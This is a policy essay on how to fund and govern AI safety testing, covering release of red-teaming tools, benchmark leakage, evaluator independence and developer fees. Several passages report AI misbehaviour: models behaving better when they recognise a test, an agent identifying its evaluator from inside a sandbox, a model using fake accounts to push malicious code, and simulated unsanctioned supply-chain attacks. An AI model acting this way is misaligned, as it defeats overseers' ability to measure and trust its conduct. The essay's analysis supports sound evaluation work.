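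In October 2023, more than 1,800 people signed an open letter, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, declaring that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". Mozilla and Columbia later hosted the meeting that François and colleagues report on, so its support for openness was to be expected. The slogan holds for most software, but publishing a test's questions can make the test useless.

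### What a released tool adds for attackers

Security professionals have argued since at least 1995 about whether to publish tools that attackers could also use. That year, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked computer networks for known weaknesses. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins, which never came. Metasploit, first released in 2003, went further by including working attacks on known flaws, and both security teams and criminals use it.

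François and colleagues quote officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who wrote in 2024 that the security community generally thinks open tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway. François and colleagues see open AI safety tools as a continuation of this debate and take the same side. The officials' view deserves weight because they deal with the consequences, but it is a judgement, not a count of attacks prevented and enabled. An important difference between AI and ordinary software is that a patch usually closes a software flaw for good, whereas a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still accept another.

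The harm from a release depends first on what attackers already have. A scanner like garak mostly looks for weaknesses that are already public, so it saves a skilled criminal little work but is nearly indispensable to a hospital with one security engineer. A new collection of attacks that work on current products would help the criminal far more. François and colleagues compare an AI system built to do harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose one to a hammer, which people can also misuse. By that comparison, most testing software is like a hammer, but a file of working attacks is closer to a weapon, even if researchers compiled it for good reasons.

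Attackers can also use downloadable models. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. People who run a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards by training it further, so they have little need for software that gets around a commercial model's filters. But a reliable way past the safeguards of the newest closed models could be very valuable to an attacker who needs an ability that only those models have.

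The decision to publish an attack should also depend on how quickly defenders can act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a way around their safeguards once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Suppose that an attack, once public, would allow five extra cases of serious misuse a day, and the developer needs 20 days to fix it. Publishing on the day of discovery would allow 100 extra cases, while waiting for the fix would prevent nearly all of them and delay other researchers by 20 days. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A government that funds red teaming should therefore set up a reporting channel before it pays anyone to publish attacks.

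Delaying publication may achieve nothing if the flaw is in a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the copies. The best protection has to be added before release. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of downloadable protein models worked well as a safeguard but might not survive further training. For downloadable models, a funder has to judge whether publishing would do more good by warning users than harm by helping attackers.

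### How published questions inflate scores

Developers train models on text gathered in bulk from the web, so a test posted online can enter the training data by accident. A developer that filters out the original file may still miss copies in forum posts, papers and translations. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in each file so that developers can easily find and remove it, but this fails when somebody copies the questions without the string. Developers can also deliberately train a model on a test, or tune it to the test's format and scoring rule.

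Even a private test can leak during use, because testers have to send the questions to the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the tester needs a firm agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this kind of inflation in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They tested models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems public since 2021, and on about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept them private. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The leading models of the time showed little sign of the problem.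 Today's models are very different, but comparing old questions with fresh ones is still a good way to look for leaks.

Suppose a model would get 60% of a test right without any leaks, but 20% of the questions have leaked and it gets 95% of those right. If the leaked questions are otherwise typical, it scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. In general, a leak raises the score by f(m − p), where f is the leaked fraction, m is the score on leaked questions and p is the score without a leak.

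| Share of questions leaked | Measured score if the true score is 60% | Measured score if the true score is 90% | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 20% | 67% | 91% | 24 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 15 points |

A leak raises a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's, so it makes models look more alike than they are. Adding more questions with the same leaked share reduces random error but not the bias. Detecting the leak takes many fresh questions. With 400 old and 400 new questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.4 points, so a tester could only just detect the 7-point inflation. A 5% leak would add 1.75 points and would probably go unnoticed.

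The effect of training a model on published test material depends on what the test measures. If the test measures knowledge of dangerous biology, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which causes a false alarm. If it measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, the model looks safer than it is. The second error is worse, because a developer may release a model that has learned to refuse the published requests and little else.

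Esposito and Zhang also model how a benchmark's validity changes over time. If validity this year is B, next year it will be (1 − δ)B + A, where A is the validity that new questions add and δ is the share lost as models improve and questions become known. If A and δ are constant, validity settles at A/δ, where losses equal additions. Suppose new questions add 20 points a year. A public test that loses 40% of its validity each year settles at 50 points, and a private one that loses 20% settles at 100. The same spending on new questions sustains twice the validity if the test is private. The public test might still be a better use of the money if it were useful to more than twice as many people. These loss rates are invented, and Esposito and Zhang assume that exposure speeds up the loss but don't measure by how much.

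### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize a test even if it has never seen the questions. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox. If a model behaves better when it expects to be watched, even a secret test can give a misleading result.

If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises three out of four tests, the measured rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, less than half the true rate. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that thinks it is in a game may do things it would not do to real people. The UK AI Security Institute could not be certain when the agent in its July incident understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

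This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than the one responsible for most of the incident. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been aware that they were being evaluated. A developer that credits better training might relax its precautions, which would be a serious error if the models behaved better because they were aware of the evaluation.

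Publishing test scenarios and logs on the web could make it easier for future models to recognize when they are being tested. This is a reason to keep current scenarios private and to vary them, but a weak reason to keep the framework private, because testers can run it with any scenario, including private ones.

Safer tests may also be easier for a model to recognise as tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the institute used Petri to simulate everything the model did, so no action could reach a real person. Simulation removes the risk that caused so much trouble in July. But a simulated company may have small inconsistencies that a real one lacks, so testers have to check whether the model noticed them.

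### Between full release and secrecy

A funder can choose among several degrees of release:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Run and check everything | Models can train on the questions, and attackers get any harmful material |
| Open framework, closed questions | Check the scoring code and write tests of their own | They must trust the questions |
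| Delayed release | Check old questions once new ones have replaced them | A mistake may come to light too late to affect a decision |
| Vetted access | Run and check the whole test, if approved | Each approved group adds a chance of a leak |
| Published methods, secret questions | Judge the design | They can't find a faulty question |

Publishing the framework but keeping the questions private is a good default for tests that inform decisions about releasing a model, because outsiders can check the code without seeing the questions.

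Delayed release can make up for some of the lost scrutiny. When a test goes into use, its owner can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single letter. Once the owner releases the questions two years later, anyone can confirm they are the originals and look for errors. Delayed release works well for arithmetic or software tasks, but instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in two years as they are now.

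Vetted access becomes riskier as the list of approved groups grows. If each group has a 2% chance of leaking the questions in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 30 groups is 45%. Giving each group a slightly different version helps the owner trace a leak. A strict list also favours well-known organisations, and a good university team with no contacts in government may never get on it.

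Keeping test questions secret makes it easier for an organisation to favour a company. Esposito and Zhang point out that it can do this without altering any scores, by choosing which abilities to test or retiring questions on which the company's model does badly. They want organisations to disclose how hard the questions are, how they checked for leaks and when they last updated the test. A dated log of retired questions, with reasons, would make it easier to spot questions retired to favour a company.

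Publishing a method in detail may eventually amount to releasing the tool. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces an evaluation, built with SecureBio, that tests whether AI agents can reproduce specialised biology software from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of their tools to prevent misuse, but this will stop working if agents become good at filling in what is missing. A question set is harder to reconstruct this way because a general description doesn't determine the exact questions.

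### What AISI releases and withholds

AISI publishes much of its software. Besides Inspect and its companion collection, it has released ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI agents under control. In October 2026 it added a program, described in its *Transect* (2026), that turns the long record of an agent's test into an interactive report. If an AI model helped sort the record, a reviewer can trace the model's judgements back to the relevant passages. An attacker would gain almost nothing from a tool like this.

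Publishing sandbox code carries a little more risk, because an attacker or an AI agent could study it to find a way out. But the UK AI Security Institute uses every part of its open sandboxing toolkit for its own tests, so it has good reason to fix any flaw that outsiders report. It has also built a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandbox containers.

AISI is more cautious about publishing the tests themselves. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* calls its tools proprietary. Its test suites at that point covered hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. When AISI opened its research platform in June 2026, it released only parts of the software behind its evaluations.

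However, it publishes some of its work on attacks. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. Developers can use such research to strengthen their products, but attackers also learn from it that the safeguards can be bypassed. For GPT-6 Astra, it published a report on the testing as well as the headline finding, which gives outsiders more to examine than a score alone would.

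AISI has also explained how it secures its most dangerous tests. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of each test as it runs, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work, about nine weeks after stopping the tests. AISI calls this the first phase and says more remains to be done.

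If a government institute with its own security team needed several teams and outside help to make these tests safe, a small group that downloads a similar test is unlikely to make it safe alone. A funder that releases a hacking test should also release the network limits and monitoring, with both switched on by default. AISI's description of its changes is also useful, because other testers can copy the precautions without getting the test.

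### What can be open at low risk

Of the five things funding can buy, code is the easiest to publish. Frameworks, log viewers, scoring programs and sandboxes give attackers little help, and publishing them lets other users find their faults. The main exception is software that includes new attacks on products people are using. Its release should wait until the developers of those products have had time to respond.

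Each set of test questions needs its own decision about publication. Practice questions, retired questions and tests of harmless skills can be public. Questions that inform decisions about releasing models should stay private while they are in use, and questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon should stay private permanently.

Computing, model access and people's time can't be copied, but a funder can publish guidance on using them, such as server settings and training courses for testers. Organisers of red-teaming exercises can release their methods and summary results straight away. They can release the successful attacks after removing personal information and waiting for developers to make repairs.

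A closed test may still deserve public money if it improves safety, most clearly when it requires secret information. The UK AI Security Institute argues that state testers are uniquely able to use such information to assess national security risks.

Cost is another reason. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that, according to testers, benchmarks that can measure new models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build because larger tests use more and more computing. Some testers get only days with a model before its release, and several groups may have to share one connection with capped use. A grant that pays only for writing questions could therefore produce an excellent test that nobody has the computing or access to run properly.

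In return for funding a closed test, taxpayers should get published results, a description of the method, and an independent review of the questions by people cleared to see them. Otherwise a weak test could keep receiving money for years because nobody outside could tell it was weak.

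## Government control, company influence and fees on developers

When a test is secret, taxpayers have to trust the people who run it, and those people depend on whoever pays and appoints them. A funder that can take away something a testing body needs can influence it without asking it to change a result, because the staff will work out which findings would be unwelcome.

A legislature that sets an annual budget can cut it after an embarrassing report, but only with a majority and only in the next budget. A president or minister who appoints the director can replace them the same day without changing the budget. A company can easily stop a voluntary gift and may care a great deal about one particular result. Companies that give to the Alignment Project can also favour the research they like. A charity has no product to protect, but if it is the largest donor in a small field, evaluators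 may adopt its view of which risks matter. A developer that pays an auditor to examine its own model has the most direct influence, because it can hire a more lenient auditor next time.

### CAISSI's budget and management

No law had yet established the American testing centre in June 2026, when the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

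A law like this one sets how much Congress may spend on the centre, but a separate appropriations bill decides each year how much the centre gets. The centre could therefore be permanent in law, with an authorised budget of $20 million, and still receive only half that sum. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the centre's budget at $15 million, above the $10 million given in other accounts, and describes even that as too little to assess models reliably.

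Appropriators also have their own reasons for funding NIST, the centre's parent agency. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which NIST's research should "enhance American competitiveness". A centre that has to justify its funding in those terms may find it easier to seek money for a study of flaws in a Chinese model than in an American one.

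So far, though, the pressure on CAISSI has come through its management. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has served as acting director since then. According to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

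The government says it acted because coordination with the Commerce Department was poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make AI policy. This is reasonable, since the centre takes part in the administration's scheme for testing models before release, and a warning that reaches decision-makers after a launch is of little use. Some people also think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but it said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

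Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, and the two former officials spoke anonymously. The turnover of directors and the silence since the summer are better documented, and are worrying in themselves. Because the reporting line is informal, outsiders cannot tell who gave which instruction. An acting director with another job would also find it hard to resist instructions.

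Congress could do more about this problem by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 90 days, unless the director gives a security reason in writing. Raising the budget to $100 million wouldn't solve it, because the centre would run more tests but the same people would decide whether to publish the results.

### The lawsuit over secret testing rules

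An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", a group that includes companies running critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

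The federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. This would deal with company influence but do less about government influence, because the centres the proposal names work under contract to the Defense Department, which also oversees the National Security Agency.

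Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices on 1 September to obtain information about the pre-release review. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them first, without legislation and with hardly any public information about how it decides. The lawsuit covers the scheme in which CAISSI takes part, but does not single out the centre's tests.

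On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The records include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages about which trusted partners may have early access to a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the list of partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists, and that the draft order contains legal advice and internal discussion. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

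Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a foreign intelligence service would like to know which infrastructure companies have early access to a powerful hacking model. It is harder to see why every line of a voluntary scheme's rules should be secret, although the government says it cannot reasonably separate any part for release. Without the rules, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat developers alike.

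Third Way points out that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, which gives them leverage over the government. But developers may not feel very free to refuse a request after the government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

### Disputes over private evaluators

Private evaluators don't depend on presidential appointments or annual budgets, but their field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. The money comes mostly from charities and from developers' payments.

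In September 2026 critics accused some of these evaluators of being too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI catastrophe among the world's most important risks. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and METR had recently hired someone from Anthropic.

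METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked for a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

An evaluator who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while one who hopes to work at OpenAI might play it down. Publishing test methods helps to expose exaggeration, because sceptics can rerun an alarming test and check the result. It does much less to expose downplaying, because nobody can rerun a test that the evaluator chose not to do.

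*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes how AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, handles conflicts of interest. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose founders include METR and Meridian Labs. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. During one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks in its report, which Bak-Coleman cites, but the checklist still recorded no conflict under employment.

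Scientific journals are stricter. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar one developer from controlling the firm that evaluates a rival, although the evaluator would have to disclose that developer's stake. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has any say in Goodfire's work for OpenAI, but a reader of the assessment would want to know about the investment.

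Well-meaning donors can also have a financial interest in the companies being audited. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees who want more accountability, according to The Decoder. Such employees often own shares in the companies they want audited. An audit group can still accept their donations, but it has good reason to disclose them.

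The evaluators themselves have proposed firmer rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a developer. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also have funding that will continue even after an unfavorable report. These are good rules, but AEF-1 would still benefit from a look-back period and a question about job offers.

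Stricter rules need not leave such a small field short of people. Suppose 300 people do this work and 15% of them move between developers and evaluators each year (both figures are invented). A one-year ban on evaluating a former employer would affect at most 45 people at a time, and they could still work on other developers' models.

Developers may influence evaluators more through access than through money. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who want to see a developer's next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one, even if they take no money from the company. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as depending on whatever access they can negotiate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. It expects developers of models that could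 pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains. A firm legal duty to provide access would cost taxpayers very little and remove much of the developers' leverage.

### How far open code protects against capture

An open licence gives users some protection if a funder starts to misuse a tool. If British ministers told AISI to remove an embarrassing test from Inspect Evals, anyone could republish the last version that contained it under another name and keep using it. Two engineers could maintain a modest copy for £240,000 a year, at the £120,000 each assumed earlier. The threat of a copy may discourage interference, since ministers would get the bad publicity without getting rid of the test.

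But a university that copies the code doesn't get AISI's agreements with developers, its secret test questions or its staff with security clearance. It could test a model only after release. It would also lack a government institute's official standing. Ministers may feel obliged to respond if their own institute reports that a model can help people build weapons, but they can ignore the same report from an unfamiliar professor.

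Open code also does not ensure that an institute publishes its findings. NIST released software and plans from its red-teaming pilot, but the report on the related event near Washington was never published. A government that wanted to control what the public learns about AI risks could leave every framework open and stop publishing results. Open licences protect well against the loss of a tool, but testing bodies also need guaranteed access to models and a right to publish.

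### The case for making developers pay

Many people think developers should pay for safety testing because they create the risk and earn the profits. Economists make a similar argument about pollution. If a factory doesn't pay for the damage it does, its products are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Charging the factory for the damage raises the price to reflect the full cost. Likewise, if each new model needs $1 million of testing, a developer that has to pay for it will think harder about whether the model is worth releasing. Free testing at public expense subsidizes some very rich companies.

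This argument has several difficulties. A small developer may earn almost nothing from a downloadable model that criminals find useful, and a government may be unable to charge a foreign developer. Testing also benefits people who have nothing to do with developers' profits, which is why American taxpayers already pay for government crash tests of cars. These points justify some public money and an exemption for very small developers, but they don't justify exempting the largest ones.

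More seriously, whoever pays the auditor may influence the result. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. An AI auditor that depended on one developer for most of its income would face a similar temptation.

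One of the best tests of a solution comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of the payment system alone is unknown. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about whether an AI model might deceive its users.

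### The AI Safety Fund and a larger pool

AI developers have already put some money into a shared pool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund with several charities in October 2023. The fund started with more than $10 million for independent research, including work on better ways to evaluate models. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit unrelated to Meridian Labs, ran it at first, which made the grants somewhat more independent of the companies.

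The fund started with about as much money as the American testing centre gets in a year. Contributions are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can decline to give again. Companies that never contributed can still use the research.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger fund on this model to pay for assessments of the companies' own systems. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19–100 billion, this comes to roughly $10–50 million per company, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, to keep them from becoming too attached to one client.

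Tying contributions to spending is a good idea because the money for testing would then grow as developers build more. But joining the plan would be voluntary, and companies have as much incentive to free ride as with any public good. That incentive is strongest for the company that expects the worst test results.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal intermediary between AI developers and auditors in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors and help new firms enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm, so the developer could not choose a lenient one.

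Accreditation responds to a complaint from the auditing business. A voluntary accord between the White House and developers relies on independent assessments, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both come from people whose firms sell audits and could gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but they are right about the danger, because a developer that only wants a certificate will prefer whoever issues one fastest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

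Neutral assignment is the strongest part of the proposal, and the Gujarat experiment supports it. An auditor has less reason to please a developer that cannot hire or dismiss it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a rival plan in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to verify that companies meet them. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also encourage leniency if developers choose their own verifiers. Fathom's plan would work better with the clearinghouse's method of assignment.

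The opt-in fee is the weakest part because, without outside pressure, the developers that most need an audit are the least likely to pay for one. Suppose five developers have a 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% chance of failing a serious audit (invented figures), and the two most likely to fail stay out. The clearinghouse would then examine three developers with an average risk of 10% and miss two with an average risk of over 30%. Customers might put pressure on developers by noticing who was missing, and government departments could refuse to buy from those that were unaudited.

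Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect independent federal agencies to become weaker. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is ambiguous, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president might be able to pressure it too. Drawing auditors by lot and publishing each draw would make it difficult to secretly assign a friendly auditor to a friendly company.

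Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee auditors, but they don't yet recommend any way of paying for audits because there is little evidence about which works best. Their caution is sensible for a permanent system but shouldn't prevent a trial. A clearinghouse could assign auditors at random for some audits, let developers choose the auditor for others, and recheck a sample of both.

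### What drug-review fees did to the reviewer

Until 1992, taxpayers paid for drug reviews in the United States, and a decision on a new medicine could take years. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for applications and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would finish reviews. Reviews became much faster, and fees now pay for most of the programme.

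Evidence that the fees made the FDA too lenient is mixed. A 2002 report by Congress's auditors found that about 3.1% of new drugs in the eight years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after. So few drugs are withdrawn that this difference could easily be due to chance. Withdrawals are also a crude measure, because a drug can harm people for years and stay on sale.

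The deadlines look more worrying than the payments. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers rushing to meet deadlines approved some drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

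Evaluators sometimes have only days to test an AI model before its launch, and a developer that pays a fee may expect a quick answer. A fee system should therefore let the auditor or the government set the timetable, even if this delays some launches.

The drug fee precedent is partly reassuring because a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its product, and it can't take a rejected application to a more lenient American regulator. Private AI auditors who compete for clients have neither protection unless a body like the clearinghouse provides it. Drug companies still have a regular opportunity to press for what they want, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal.

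Fees don't prevent political control, either. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and funded it through mandatory fees on companies and brokers. The board doesn't need an annual grant from Congress, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its budget. The commission removed the board's chairman in 2021, and his successor left in 2025 at the request of the commission's new chairman.

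### Raising $50 million from taxes or from five developers

A $50 million-a-year testing programme would add about 30 cents a year to the average American income tax bill. Including the 30% cost of taxation assumed earlier, the total cost to society would be $65 million a year.

Alternatively, the government could raise the $50 million through a levy on five developers. Suppose they spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion a year on AI infrastructure, for a total of $250 billion. A levy of 0.02% would raise the full amount, with the largest developer paying $20 million and the smallest $4 million. A charge this small would hardly affect what they build, so it would probably cost society less than the tax would, though developers would pass some of it on to customers through higher prices.

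If the levy is voluntary and the largest developer leaves, the programme loses 40% of its budget at once. To fill the gap, the other four would have to pay 0.033%, raising the smallest contribution from $4 million to $6.7 million. Each of them would then have more reason to leave as well. The largest developer could also make the programme's managers nervous about a critical report just by mentioning that it might leave.

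| | General taxation | Voluntary levy | Compulsory levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, about 30 cents per return | Developers that agree to join | All five developers, in proportion to spending |
| If the largest developer leaves | The budget stays at $50 million | The budget falls to $30 million, or the others pay two-thirds more | It can leave only by closing or moving out of reach |
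| Who can threaten the budget | Congress and the president | Any large contributor | Congress, and companies that lobby it |

The compulsory levy is the best of these options for keeping the programme independent of any single payer, but it needs a law, and the government could still interfere through appointments. A reserve would help whatever the source of funding. With $25 million in reserve, the programme could run for six months with no income, or for 15 months after losing the largest developer's $20 million. This would give it time to publish an unwelcome finding and look for other funding.

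A programme funded by general taxation would have less to lose by recommending a pause in building larger models than one funded by a levy on developers, an advantage that the figures don't include. A levy-funded programme needs developers to keep spending, so its managers might hesitate to recommend a pause even if they thought it was necessary.

### Fees for audits and public money for shared tools

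A fee suits an audit because the audit has an obvious customer. The auditor examines one developer's model, the cost rises with each model examined, and the developer gets a report it can show to its own customers and insurers. If the developer doesn't pay, the auditor can decline the work without affecting anyone else's audit. When developers release fewer models, fee income falls, but so does the amount of auditing to be done.

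None of this is true of an evaluation framework. Hospitals, universities and governments use Inspect, as do developers, and most of these users create none of the risk. Charging them would exclude small users and save almost nothing. A framework also needs about the same upkeep however many models developers release, because packages break at the same rate, but a surcharge on audits would raise less in years with fewer releases. If each audit cost $1 million and included a 5% surcharge for shared tools, the tools would get $2 million in a year with 40 audits and $1.25 million in a year with 25.

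Developers' money carries less risk when it pays for shared code than when it pays for test questions or audits. If a company pressed the maintainers of an open framework to weaken a scoring program, anyone could read the change and keep using the old version. A company that helped choose secret test questions could do far more damage before anyone found out. A compulsory levy on developers could therefore reasonably help pay for shared tools, provided the amount was fixed for several years and developers had no vote on how the maintainers spent it.
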